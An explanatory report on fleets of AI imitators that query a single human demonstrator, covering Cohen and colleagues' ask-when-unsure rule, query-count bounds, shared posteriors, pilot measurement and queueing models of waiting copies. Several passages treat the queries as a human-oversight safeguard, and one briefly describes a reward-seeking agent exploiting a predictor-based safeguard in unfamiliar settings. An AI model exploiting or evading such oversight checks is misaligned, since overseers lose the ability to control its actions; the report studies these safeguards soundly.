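# Many AI imitators, one human demonstrator: query load, waiting times and safety thresholds

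## An imitator that asks when unsure, and what copying it changes

In imitation learning, a machine learning system (the imitator) learns to act from the choices of a person (the demonstrator). In many versions, engineers collect the demonstrator's choices, train the imitator on them and then run it alone. In interactive versions, the demonstrator stays on call. The imitator acts by itself when its data leave little doubt about what the demonstrator would do. Otherwise it sends a query, a request for the demonstrator to choose the action. Some proposals for safe AI depend on these queries, because an imitator that guesses in an unfamiliar situation may do something the demonstrator never would.

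Suppose a travel agency employs one client-relations expert, who has learned over the years what sort of restaurant each client enjoys. The agency trains an imitator on her choices and runs a fleet of 100 copies, each looking after its own clients and asking her when unsure. She would get a question now and then from one copy, but she may get one every few minutes from 100, and while she answers copy 12, copies 40 and 77 have clients waiting. The agency can accept idle copies, hire more experts, or let copies act without an answer in situations where they would previously have waited for one. This report calls the last option loosening.

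No published study appears to treat exactly the case where many copies of an imitator share one human demonstrator. To judge whether the rule "ask when unsure" still works there, and for how many copies, one has to combine the theory of one imitator with one demonstrator, the much older theory of many customers sharing one server, and practical experience with people who help fleets of robots and driverless cars. Some steps between these sources and the answer have to be inferred.

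### How the imitator decides whether to ask

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) develops the theory of an imitator that asks when unsure, in a world that never restarts. Earlier formal work had assumed restarts, as when a driving system gets a new car after every crash. A system with only one car has no restarts, and neither does a sales representative, who cannot reset a relationship with a client. Without restarts, one early mistake can lead to situations that no training data cover. The imitator therefore learns while it acts, with no separate training phase, and can send a query at any time.

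The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model assigns a probability to each action the demonstrator might take next, based on everything that has happened so far. The list may be infinite as long as it is countable, so in principle it can include every computer program that computes such probabilities. Each model has a positive starting weight, and the weights add up to one.

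When the demonstrator answers a query, the imitator updates the weights on its models by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action she chose, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The imitator's own actions don't change the weights, so it never treats its own output as evidence about her. It also learns nothing about her between answers, however many actions it takes.

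A setting called alpha, a number between 0 and 1, determines which models the imitator considers. The imitator ranks the models from highest weight to lowest and keeps a model in the top set if that model's weight is at least alpha times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. A smaller alpha keeps less likely models in the set, so the imitator is more cautious and queries more often. Cohen and colleagues recommend an alpha a few orders of magnitude below the starting weight of the true model. The designers don't know which model is true, so they have to estimate that weight, and the paper offers no general method for doing so.

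Then comes the choice of action. For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and takes the action on its own with exactly that probability. The lowest values usually add up to less than one. What is left over is the query probability, the chance that the imitator hands the choice to the demonstrator at this step. An example with two models and two actions:

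| | Action A | Action B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Lowest value | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The imitator plays A with probability 0.6, plays B with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3.

Here, "unsure" means that the models in the top set disagree about how often the demonstrator takes each action, and queries come from this disagreement. If Model 2 were the only one left in the set, the imitator would play A six times in ten and B four times in ten, and it would never ask, even though nobody could predict its next move. A demonstrator may vary her choices on purpose, and a good imitator should vary them too.

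In the same example, suppose both models start with weight 0.5 and alpha is 0.1. If the imitator asks and the demonstrator picks B, the weights move to 0.2 for Model 1 and 0.8 for Model 2. A second B takes Model 1 down to about 0.06, below alpha, and it drops out. Answers of A separate the models more slowly because both give A the higher probability, so Model 2 drops out only after six in a row. With alpha at 0.001, the same eliminations take five answers of B or eighteen of A. The smaller alpha requires more questions but makes the imitator less likely to drop the true model by chance. If Model 2 is the true one, the first six answers will all be A about 5% of the time. An imitator with the larger alpha would then drop Model 2 and stop asking, since only Model 1 would remain, so it would never correct the error. Eighteen answers of A in a row would happen about once in 10,000 runs.

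As long as the true model is in the top set, the lowest value for any action cannot exceed the demonstrator's probability of taking it. So the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than she is to take it. Cohen and colleagues derive their safety theorems from this. The theorems limit how likely the imitator can make an event that would have been very unlikely with her in charge. Another theorem bounds how much the imitator queries over its lifetime.

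In the paper's own travel agency example, the expert serves three clients and describes each restaurant by four yes-or-no features: plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and whether it will look good on Instagram. For each client and feature, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives twelve unknown numbers and about half a million possible models. A client quits once the record of recommendations makes some other set of preferences more than 100 times as likely as the client's real one, so a client who always wants a Michelin star quits after one recommendation without it.

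Cohen and colleagues set alpha at one part in a hundred trillion and ran the imitator for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. It sent an average of about 487 queries per run, and no client ever quit. A client needs a restaurant on three steps in eight, or roughly 12,300 times per run, so the imitator queried the expert for about 4% of recommendations. This is a more informative measure than the share of all steps, about 1.5%, because on most steps no client needs anything and all the models agree that the expert does nothing. At step 1,000 of one run, models in the top set gave a certain combination of features for the second client probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator cautiously used the lowest of these as its probability of choosing that combination without asking.

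Nobody can run the full calculation over all computer programs, and a toy example with half a million simple models is far less complex than a person. Working systems therefore use rougher signs of doubt. Cohen and colleagues point to experiments in which an imitator defers to the demonstrator when several separately trained networks disagree, or when its predicted error passes a set level, called a query threshold. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists requests for help among the standard forms of interactive imitation and notes that thresholds control how often a person has to step in. Random queries and threshold queries differ mathematically, but both take up the time of the person who answers.

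### Why anyone would run many copies

A good imitator is about as good at the work as the demonstrator, so the gain from building one has to come mostly from speed and number. The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* takes this to its limit by proposing to put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them things, record what they type in response, and learn the whole group's policy from the record. The imitations could run much faster than a human thinks, and "we could make very many of them". The post asks whether enough of them could prevent anyone from building an unfriendly artificial general intelligence. A comment below the post suggests arranging the copies in a flexible management hierarchy, where some copies allocate resources among the others.

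The case for preferring imitators to other powerful systems rests on safety. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one. They contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be competent, whether or not they act like humans. The claim is not settled. Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments against it, most of which describe a subroutine inside the imitator that takes over its behaviour for its own ends, and they concede that one of their replies is not a knockdown argument.

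Commenters on the forum post raise a more practical objection. Imitations accurate enough to be safe may need far more data about people, and more computing power, than a general AI that only has to be capable. Less careful developers could then build such an AI before safe imitations are ready. If that is right, anyone who runs a fleet of imitators will be in a hurry, and the time copies spend waiting for answers will seem wasteful.

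The argument from good imitation also covers only an imitator that imitates well, which is hardest when it has little evidence of what the demonstrator would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines a common safeguard in which a reward-seeking agent is penalized for straying from a model that predicts a trusted policy. The safeguard is unreliable when that model is a Bayesian predictor, because in unfamiliar settings the predictor has to leave some probability on odd actions, and the agent can exploit this. The paper's alternative builds on the 2022 imitator, which asks for help when it is uncertain. A fleet that stops asking in order to save time therefore loses a protection that prediction alone does not provide.

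The forum post's proposal avoids the problem of the shared expert. Its designers would record enough behaviour, freeze the policy once they were satisfied, and copy the frozen version. Frozen copies send no queries, so nobody has to wait, but they also cannot flag a situation that the recordings never covered. The shared expert becomes a problem when someone wants both the number of copies in the post and the live queries in the theory.

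### What the single-imitator setting takes for granted

Most research on imitation does not treat the demonstrator's time as scarce. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), a survey, describes the conventional setting as one with a single expert, whom the learner assumes to be reliable and easy to query. Cohen and colleagues do want few queries, and they mention limited access to the demonstrator as a reason. But their query probability depends only on the weights and on what has happened so far, not on her workload. In the two-model example, a copy asks with probability 0.3 whether the expert is free or has fifty questions waiting. This is right for safety, since her being busy does not make the copy any better informed, but it also means that the rule itself does not limit the number of questions to what she can answer.

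Cohen and colleagues' setting has four conditions that matter here: one imitator, one history, immediate answers, and a world that does not change until the answer arrives. They do not discuss copies, so how copying affects each condition is an inference from their definitions.

A single imitator has at most one question open at any time, because the next situation arises only after the demonstrator has acted. A hundred copies can have a hundred questions open at once, but the demonstrator can attend to only one at a time.

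In the theory, every model predicts the demonstrator's next action from a single history of past actions and observations, but each copy in a fleet has its own history. The designers could let each copy keep its own weights, in which case the demonstrator teaches the same lesson up to 100 times. Or they could keep one set of weights, called a shared posterior in this report, and update it with the answers given to every copy. Bayes' rule allows this as long as her answer to a copy depends only on what that copy shows her. A human demonstrator won't quite meet this condition, because she remembers her exchanges with other copies. If she tells copy 17 in the morning that a restaurant has gone downhill, she will remember it when copy 18 asks in the afternoon, and nothing in copy 18's history will explain her answer.

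The designers can still keep a single history in principle, because the theory puts almost no restrictions on the environment. They may treat the whole fleet as one imitator whose environment presents the situation of copy 1, then of copy 2, and so on, all in one long record. The demonstrator's memory of this morning is then part of that record, and the theorems can apply to the fleet as they stand. But the record must be complete up to each step before the imitator can take the next one, so when copy 17 asks, the other 99 must stop until the demonstrator has answered. No operator would accept that for long, and once the other copies carry on, the fleet is outside the setting for which Cohen and colleagues proved their results.

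The remaining two conditions concern time. In the formal setting, the demonstrator's answer becomes the action for the same step at which the imitator asked, with no option to wait. The environment does nothing until that action, then produces its next observation in response. Even a single real imitator fits these conditions imperfectly, because an expert with nothing else to do still needs a few minutes to think about a restaurant. Copying makes the fit much worse, because the delay then includes the time she takes over every question ahead in the queue, which has no fixed upper limit. Meanwhile, the client gets hungry, the restaurant fills up, or the client books elsewhere.

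Delay also undermines a condition that Cohen and colleagues call fairness. Their strongest results, including the one about unlikely events, require that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to the record of who chose which action. A recommendation must have the same effect whether it came from the imitator or the expert. In a busy fleet it will not, because a copy's own recommendation reaches the client within seconds, while the same recommendation from the expert may arrive forty minutes later, to a client who has noticed the delay. The expert may also break the condition. If she answers her eightieth question of the day more hastily than her third, her behaviour depends on how often the copies have asked, so their questions have changed the behaviour they are learning to imitate.

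The theory requires the true demonstrator to be among the models on the list, which Cohen and colleagues themselves call infeasible in many contexts. Copying the imitator doesn't make this assumption more doubtful, but with a hundred copies, any resulting mistake can happen in a hundred places.

### The demonstrator as a service desk

Once copies wait for a person, they form a queue like the one at a supermarket checkout, and the terms of queueing theory apply. An arrival is a query that reaches the demonstrator. The service time is how long she takes to answer one query, not counting the wait before she starts. Utilisation is the share of her working time that she spends answering. The backlog is the number of queries waiting or being answered at a given moment. A blocked copy is one that has stopped until its answer comes.

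Suppose, to use invented but modest figures, that each copy makes 20 recommendations a day and queries the expert on about 4% of them, the average in the toy experiment. Each answer takes her five minutes, and she works eight hours a day. One copy then sends fewer than one query a day and takes up four minutes of her time, a utilisation below 1%. A hundred copies send about 80 queries and take up 400 minutes, or 83% of her day. At 120 copies, her day is full. At 130, the fleet sends 104 queries and she can answer 96, so about eight are left over each evening. After five such days, about 40 copies are blocked if nothing else changes.

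A fleet differs from a helpline in ways that can both lower and raise the query rate. A copy waiting for an answer sends no new queries, so a long backlog slows its own growth, but the waiting copies do no work. If the copies share a posterior, each answer can also settle the same doubt for all the others, so queries become less frequent as the fleet learns. Early on, the rate will be well above the 4% average.

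Queues also form before utilisation reaches 100%. At 83% the expert still has 80 free minutes a day, but queries arrive at uneven intervals. Three may come within a minute, and the copy that sent the third then waits ten minutes before she starts on its question. Later she may get no queries for half an hour, and she cannot use that time to work ahead. The closer she is to full utilisation, the less idle time she has to clear one cluster before the next forms. An agency that looked only at her average workload would see that she has time for 100 copies, but would underestimate how often they wait.

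## Estimating how many questions the copies will ask

The travel agency's workload figures assumed a query on 4% of recommendations, a rate taken from a toy experiment. To work out how many copies its expert can support, an agency needs to estimate the rate for its own work and how it changes as copies are added. Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much a single imitator asks. The limit is far too high to plan with, but its derivation shows what the number of questions depends on and why copies that pool their answers can ask fewer.

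### A limit on one imitator's questions

Take the query probability at each step, cube it, and add up the cubes over the imitator's whole, endless life. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected total is at most

S = |A| × (24/w + 12) / alpha³

where |A| is the number of actions to choose from and w is the starting weight of the true model of the demonstrator.

The cube appears because the imitator learns only when it asks. The proof starts with a Bayesian predictor that sees every outcome. The lowest probabilities that its top models give each outcome add up to one minus some gap. The squares of these gaps have a finite expected sum, because every outcome helps to eliminate wrong models. For the imitator, this gap is the query probability. The imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only if it asks, so the squared gap counts towards the limit only with that probability. Multiplying the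 square by the probability gives the cube.

Low query probabilities therefore use up very little of the total. A thousand steps with a query probability of 0.1 add 1 to the sum of cubes, as much as one certain query, although they produce about 100 questions. The theorem also allows the questions to go on forever. If the query probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million.

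To get a limit on the number of questions, note that the expected number in t steps is the expected sum of the query probabilities. For a given sum of cubes, the plain sum is largest when the probability is the same at every step. Each probability is then (S/t)^(1/3), so

expected queries in t steps ≤ t × (S/t)^(1/3) = t^(2/3) × S^(1/3)

Cohen and colleagues use this inequality in an appendix while proving another theorem. It means that multiplying the number of steps by eight only quadruples the limit, so the permitted rate per step halves.

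### From one imitator to a fleet

Cohen and colleagues prove nothing about copies, so the extension to a fleet is a derivation from their theorem. Suppose N copies take turns, and every answer updates the shared posterior before the next copy moves, so that the fleet counts as one imitator. If each copy takes T steps, this imitator takes NT steps, and the limit becomes

expected queries of the whole fleet ≤ (NT)^(2/3) × S^(1/3)

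If each copy keeps its own weights, the limit for one copy applies N times over, giving N × T^(2/3) × S^(1/3). For 100 copies, the total limit is 100 times the single-copy limit with separate learning, but only about 22 times with sharing. Sharing therefore lowers the limit by a factor of N^(1/3), or about 4.6 for 100 copies. The limit still grows with the number of copies, so a large enough fleet could ask more questions than one person can answer, even with perfect sharing.

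The shared limit holds only if the list contains a model that predicts the demonstrator's answer from the combined record of all copies, including which copy is asking. If she judges each case on its own, the designers can easily build this model by taking a model of how she answers a single copy and applying it to the part of the record that belongs to the copy now asking. The starting weight can stay the same. If she remembers what other copies told her, the list must also contain a correct model of that memory, which is more complicated and would normally start with a lower weight.

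The limit on the number of questions grows with the fourth power of 1/w, because S contains 1/w directly and alpha has to shrink along with w, which brings in three more factors. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness of their approach and do not know whether a better rate is possible. For a fleet of 100, a starting weight only about three times lower cancels the entire gain in the limit from sharing.

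Sharing a posterior also changes the risk of error. Cohen and colleagues show that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − alpha/w, so a fleet with one shared posterior loses the true model with probability at most alpha/w. If 100 copies learn separately, the chance that at least one of them loses it can be up to 100 times as high. But if the shared posterior loses the true model, all 100 copies are wrong together.

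### Why the limit cannot serve as a forecast

The travel-agency experiment shows how loose the limit is. It has 17 actions, counting the option of doing nothing, and w is about 2 in a million if the roughly half a million models start with equal weight. With alpha at 10^-14, S is about 2 × 10^50, and the limit for the 32,768 steps of a run is about 6 × 10^19 queries. An imitator that asked at every step would send only 32,768, and the measured average was 487, give or take 53.

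In general, the limit falls below one query per step only after more than S steps. Choosing a different alpha doesn't help, because S is still about 3 × 10^25 even when alpha equals w, where the guarantee about keeping the true model becomes empty. Small model lists have the same problem. In the earlier example with two models, two actions and alpha at 0.1, S is 120,000, so the limit isn't useful for the first 120,000 steps. A direct calculation for that example, with Model 2 as the true one, gives an average of between seven and eight questions before one model drops out and the imitator permanently stops asking.

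The theorem is therefore evidence that, under its assumptions, questions become rarer over time. Predicting how many will arrive on a given day requires measurement.

### What the toy experiment implies for 100 copies

The 487 queries fit well with an estimate of how many answers the imitator needed. If the expert says yes to one feature of one client with probability 1/3, the hardest wrong model to eliminate puts that probability at 2/3. Every "no" doubles the odds in favour of the true model, and every "yes" halves them. Two answers in three are "no", so on average the odds double once every three answers. An alpha of 10^-14 requires between 46 and 47 doublings, or about 140 answers. Each answer covers all four of a client's features, but the questions continue until the slowest feature is learned, so one client takes somewhat more than 140 answers and three clients take somewhat more than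 420.

On this reading, 487 is close to the total number of questions needed to learn the expert's twelve numbers, however long the run lasts. Most of the questions must come early. At the start, the models differ so much that the imitator asks on 80 of every 81 recommendations. By step 1,000 of the run that Cohen and colleagues describe in detail, the imitator had almost learned the tastes of client 1, who needs a restaurant on a quarter of all steps, but it still had much to learn about clients 2 and 3, who each need one on a sixteenth of steps. The 4% is an average over an early burst of questions and a long period with hardly any.

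Suppose 100 copies do this work and all their clients fall into the same three types. The expert still answers 96 questions a day.

| Arrangement | Answers needed | Expert's working days |
|---|---|---|
| One imitator (measured) | 487 | 5 |
| 100 copies, each learning separately | about 48,700 | about 507 |
| 100 copies sharing every answer at once | about 487 | 5 |

If the copies learned separately, the demonstrator would spend about two years answering questions, nearly all of them repeats. Sharing her answers cuts the number of questions by a factor of 100 here, far more than the factor of 4.6 in the formal limit, because the copies stop asking once they know the twelve numbers.

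But sharing does not spread those questions out over time. A hundred copies make 2,000 recommendations on their first day, enough to raise most of the 487 questions, and the expert can answer only 96 that day. The agency can avoid this by having her answer questions for a week before it starts the fleet. Cohen and colleagues also suggest a starting period of uninterrupted queries, but they do so to raise the weight of the true model before their limits begin to apply. They expect the weight to rise exponentially if many models disagree with the true one during that period, and only slightly if the models agree at first and each departs from the truth at some later step. Similarly, a week of typical clients will teach the copies little about a kind of client who first appears in month three.

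### Learning from similar situations

In the toy experiment, a copy knows exactly which client it is serving. Real situations rarely repeat, so the number of later questions one answer saves depends on how far it carries over to similar situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) makes such carryover the central assumption of its theory. The learner can ask a mentor, who has a fixed policy and shows what she would do in the current situation. The learner never observes rewards, so it can learn which actions are safe only by asking. A motivating example is a doctor who oversees several AI surgeons, but the formal model has only one learner, and the mentor answers immediately.

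In the model, each situation is a point in n-dimensional space. The mentor's action in one situation may be less suitable in another, but the loss is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. Their example is two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm across and one 3.1 mm, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the description of the situation would have to place the two spots far apart.

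The learner proposes an action and looks for the nearest situation in which it asked because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that action. If this situation is too far away, it asks. It also asks at random now and then, to keep its predictions of the mentor accurate. Over T steps, the expected number of queries grows no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + a smoothness term + expected diameter^n)

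up to a constant factor. Here d measures how complicated the mentor's possible policies are, the smoothness term depends on how concentrated the arriving situations may be, and the diameter is the largest distance between any two situations that the learner meets. The exponent is below one, so the query rate falls towards zero, and the learner's total reward also comes close to the mentor's, in the sense that the average shortfall per step goes to zero. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, had the weaker exponent (4n+1)/(4n+2), and it covered only the avoidance of catastrophe.

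The number of questions rises steeply with the number of dimensions, because the learner has to cover the space with answered questions. If each answer covers a tenth of the space's width in every dimension, one dimension takes ten answers and four take about 10,000. The table compares the growth that the two theories permit. Its last two columns are calculated from the exponents and omit the constants, which differ between the theories.

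| Theory | Exponent | Queries from 100 sharing copies, relative to one copy | Extra experience that halves the query rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 2/3 | 22 times | 8 times |
| Plaut and colleagues, n = 1 | 3/4 | 32 times | 16 times |
| Plaut and colleagues, n = 4 | 9/10 | 63 times | 1,024 times |
| Plaut and colleagues, n = 10 | 21/22 | 81 times | 4 million times |

Plaut and colleagues describe the result as barely sublinear for large n and say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. In four dimensions, for example, a learner set up for a million steps asks random questions alone on a quarter of them. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the burden considerably, since the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking. The learner must also measure the distance between situations perfectly, and nobody knows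 how to do that in general.

Applying these results to a fleet again requires a derivation. In the part of the theory that deals only with avoiding catastrophe, the next situation may depend in any way on what happened before, so the situations of many copies can form one sequence, with NT steps in place of T. The part about reward is harder to extend because each situation has to follow from the one just before it, and in a fleet the next situation belongs to a different copy. One could treat the whole fleet as a single situation, but describing 100 copies this way would take 100 times as many dimensions.

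As the number of steps grows, Plaut and colleagues also shrink the distance within which a situation counts as familiar, because the total risk over all steps has to stay small. For 100 copies in four dimensions, the distance falls to about 40% of its value for one copy. If an operator adds copies but keeps the single-copy distance, the copies will ask fewer questions than the theory requires.

### Where sharing stops helping

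Sharing saves questions only if an answer to one copy also helps another. In a 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues construct a case where this fails completely. They divide the possible situations into many sections and choose the right action in each independently, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, they can choose enough sections that most never receive an answer. The learner can only guess in those sections, and over a long enough run it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

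A fleet whose copies do unrelated jobs resembles this construction. Suppose each of the 100 copies has three clients of its own, and knowing one client's taste doesn't help predict another's. The expert now has 1,200 numbers to teach instead of twelve, and the copies need about 48,700 answers whether or not they share them. In Plaut and colleagues' formula, the diameter reflects how varied the situations are. If the fleet meets situations twice as far apart as one copy would, the last term becomes 16 times as large in four dimensions and 1,024 times as large in ten.

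Putting unrelated jobs into one posterior can increase the number of questions. With 1,200 unknown numbers, the true model starts with a weight of about 10^-573. If the designers set alpha well below that weight, as recommended, and keep the experiment's ratio between the two, eliminating one wrong value takes nearly 5,800 answers instead of 140. Clients 2 and 3 of each copy need only about 2,000 restaurants each in an entire run, so the expert would still be choosing most of their restaurants when the run ends. It is better to pool answers within a type of work and keep separate posteriors for unrelated types.

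The other difficulty is that new situations keep arriving. Suppose the agency has 300 unrelated clients and replaces 5% of them every month. The 15 new clients each need about 160 answers, which adds up to about 2,400 questions a month, or roughly 110 per working day. This is more than the expert can handle, and the load does not fall as the fleet gains experience. This is consistent with the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, which assumes that some model on the list already has the right probabilities for every client who will ever come. A realistic list will not contain such a model if clients with new tastes keep arriving.

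A recent follow-up, *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), considers what a system can learn without asking anyone. It notes that a human supervisor for every system may become impractical as the number of systems grows. The learner either follows an existing policy or does nothing, which is always safe but teaches it nothing. If situations come from a fixed distribution, the learner can gradually extend the range in which it acts, and its average loss compared with the best choices goes to zero. No method can guarantee this if every situation is very far from anything familiar, because any trial might be disastrous and the learner has to keep doing nothing. So if a fleet constantly meets unfamiliar work, someone has to keep answering the copies' questions, or they have to leave that work undone.

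### Measuring the rate in a pilot

Theory does not predict how many questions the copies will ask, so the operator needs a pilot. The procedure below is based on the results above, but no published study has tested it on a fleet of imitators.

The basic measure is queries per working copy-hour. Including the time blocked copies spend waiting would understate the rate. The pilot should use the same alpha or query threshold as the planned fleet, the same arrangement for sharing answers, and few enough copies that the demonstrator can reply almost at once. Late answers make sharing less effective because several copies may ask the same question before the first reply arrives. With Cohen and colleagues' rule, engineers can count the questions and also add up the query probabilities at all steps. The two totals have the same expected value, but the sum of probabilities leaves out the noise from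 randomly deciding at each step whether to ask.

The pilot's average question rate is a poor forecast because the rate usually falls as the copies learn. Suppose four sharing copies ask 100 questions in their first 100 copy-hours and 220 in their first 400. If the total follows a power law in copy-hours, its exponent is about 0.57. The average rate over the pilot is 0.55 questions per copy-hour, but the rate at the end is the exponent times the average, or about 0.31. If 100 copies start from the pilot's posterior and do the same kind of work, the demonstrator can expect about 31 questions an hour at first. After one 40-hour week, the curve predicts about 11 an hour.

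At five minutes per answer, the demonstrator can answer 12 questions an hour. She has time for 480 in that first week, but the forecast is about 640. The operator could start with fewer copies or extend the pilot until the question rate is lower. If the copies learned separately, the operator couldn't base the forecast on the pilot's total experience. Each of the 100 new copies would start at a beginner's high question rate, so the operator would have to multiply the curve for a single copy by 100.

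A curve like this always falls towards zero, but the real rate may not. The engineers should record what type of work each question concerns and whether the client or situation is new. If questions about new clients stay at 0.05 per copy-hour while all others decline, a fleet of 100 copies will send at least five questions an hour as long as new clients keep coming. They should forecast these questions separately, from the expected number of new clients and the number of questions each one causes.

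The engineers can also use the pilot to test how well answers carry over to new clients. They give a fresh copy the shared posterior, assign it clients no copy has served, and compare the number of questions it asks in its first 20 hours with the number asked by a copy that started from nothing. If it asks 30% as many, most of what the earlier copies learned is useful for new clients. If it asks just as many, the operator should plan as though the copies learned separately, at least for that type of work.

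One pilot leaves considerable uncertainty. If questions arrived independently, a count of 487 would typically vary by about 22 between runs. In the travel-agency experiment it varied by 53, probably because a few unlucky early answers keep wrong models in the top set and lead to many further questions. Real work is less uniform than the toy experiment, so the margin should be wider. The operator can narrow it by enlarging the fleet in stages, say from 4 copies to 10 and then to 25, and refitting the curve each time. If a stage produces many more questions than the forecast plus its margin, the new copies have probably met work that the pilot did not contain, and the operator should identify that work before adding more copies.

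## Calculating waiting times and the number of blocked copies

A pilot shows how many questions a copy asks per hour of work. If the operator also times the demonstrator's answers, they can use queueing theory to calculate the average wait and the average number of blocked copies. Suppose 30 copies each work for 60 minutes on average between questions, and the demonstrator takes 2 minutes on average to answer each question. About four copies are then blocked at a typical moment, and an answer takes about nine minutes to arrive, even though she seems to have time for about 30 copies.

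People who run several AI agents already face this problem. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that are waiting for the same person to answer a question. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. These agents lack a fact about their task, whereas an imitator is unsure what the demonstrator would do, but in both cases one person has to answer. The number of agents per person is also growing. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of the company's own daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. Over an eight-hour day, that is seven or eight agents working without a break.

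### Little's law

Little's law connects the number of blocked copies to the time they wait:

average number of blocked copies = questions per hour × average hours from question to answer

For example, if a fleet sends 20 questions an hour and each answer takes six minutes, or a tenth of an hour, an average of two copies are blocked at any time. *Little's Law*, by Little and Graves, describes the average waiting time and the average number waiting as important measurements for any manager of a service.

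A textbook section, *Some Important Relationships in Queueing Theory*, derives the law by calculating the total time that questions stay open over a long period in two ways. This total equals the number of questions times the average time each stays open. It also equals the length of the period times the average number of open questions. Setting the two equal and dividing by the length of the period gives the law. The argument requires only that the averages converge in the long run, so it applies to any pattern of questions and any order in which the demonstrator answers them.

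An operator can use the law to check a fleet's records, since any two of the three quantities determine the third. To forecast the wait before the fleet exists, the operator also needs a model of how the queue forms.

### Why a helpline is the wrong comparison

The most familiar model is an open queue, in which requests come from outside at a steady rate, however many are already waiting. A helpline with thousands of potential callers works roughly like this. In the simplest version, with one person answering, the average time from question to answer is

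1 / (answers she can give per hour − questions per hour)

The demonstrator in the example can give 30 answers an hour. If each copy asks once an hour, the wait is 1/20 of an hour, or three minutes, with ten copies and six minutes with 20. With 29 copies, the formula gives a full hour. By Little's law, all 29 copies would then be blocked on average. But if every copy were blocked, none would be asking the questions needed to keep the queue that long. With 30 or more copies, the formula gives no waiting time because the queue would grow forever.

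An open queue mistakenly counts blocked copies among those that can still ask, but this matters little when very few are blocked. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) uses an open queue to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if every car drove itself and occasionally asked for help. With 25.3 million cars on the road, one request per car every 397 hours and five minutes per request, about 5,300 cars, or 0.02%, are receiving help at any moment. Excluding them would barely change the number of requests.

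An open queue can also be reasonable when a waiting machine keeps producing work. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) applies one to a remote pilot who makes radio calls for up to 12 air taxis. While a call waits, the aircraft flies on towards the next checkpoint, where the pilot has to make another call.

*SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, models the cases that agents pass to human operators as an open queue with several operators. It concludes that designers cannot choose the rule for passing on cases separately from the number of operators. This also holds for a fleet of imitators, but the open-queue formula overestimates the delay if copies stop while they wait for an answer.

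### The machine-repair model

Engineers have long used a more suitable model to study factories. A fixed number of machines run until they break down, and one repairman fixes them in turn. A broken machine cannot break again until he repairs it. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) notes that an early analysis of a time-shared computer used the same model, with people at terminals in place of the machines and the computer in place of the repairman. A fleet of imitators reverses these roles, with the AI copies as the machines and the human demonstrator as the repairman.

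*Basic Queueing Theory* (Sztrik, 2016) sets out the standard version, called a finite-source queue. Applied to a fleet, it assumes N identical copies and one demonstrator, who answers questions in order of arrival. Each copy works for a random time with average g, asks a question, and stops until it has the answer. The demonstrator takes a random time with average s to answer each question. All these times are independent and follow exponential distributions, which means that the chance that a period of working or answering ends in the next minute does not depend on how long it has already lasted.

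The rule of Cohen and colleagues produces nearly this pattern of questions as long as the query probability stays constant, because the imitator makes a fresh random draw at every step. According to the lecture notes *Machine-repairmen problem*, the long-run averages depend on the working times only through their mean, so copies that ask at fairly regular intervals give the same result. The spread of the answering times does affect these averages.

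Under these assumptions, the probability that the demonstrator is idle is

p₀ = 1 / [the sum, for k from 0 to N, of N!/(N − k)! × (s/g)^k]

and the other averages follow from it:

answers per minute = (1 − p₀) / s

working copies = (1 − p₀) × g/s

blocked copies = N − (1 − p₀) × g/s

minutes from question to answer = N × s/(1 − p₀) − g

The demonstrator is busy for a fraction 1 − p₀ of the time and takes s minutes on average to answer a question, so she gives (1 − p₀)/s answers per minute. After each answer, a copy works for g minutes on average. By Little's law, the average number of working copies is the answer rate times g, and the remaining copies are blocked. By the same law, the average time from question to answer is the average number of blocked copies divided by the answer rate.

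For ten copies in the example, p₀ is 0.68, so the demonstrator is busy 32% of the time. It gives 9.6 answers an hour. On average, 9.56 copies are working and 0.44 are blocked, and an answer arrives 2.8 minutes after the question.

| Copies started | Demonstrator busy | Copies working | Copies blocked | Minutes from question to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 9.6 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 62% | 18.6 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
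| 30 | 87% | 26.0 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| 40 | 99% | 29.6 | 10.4 | 21 |
| 60 | almost 100% | 30.0 | 30 | 60 |

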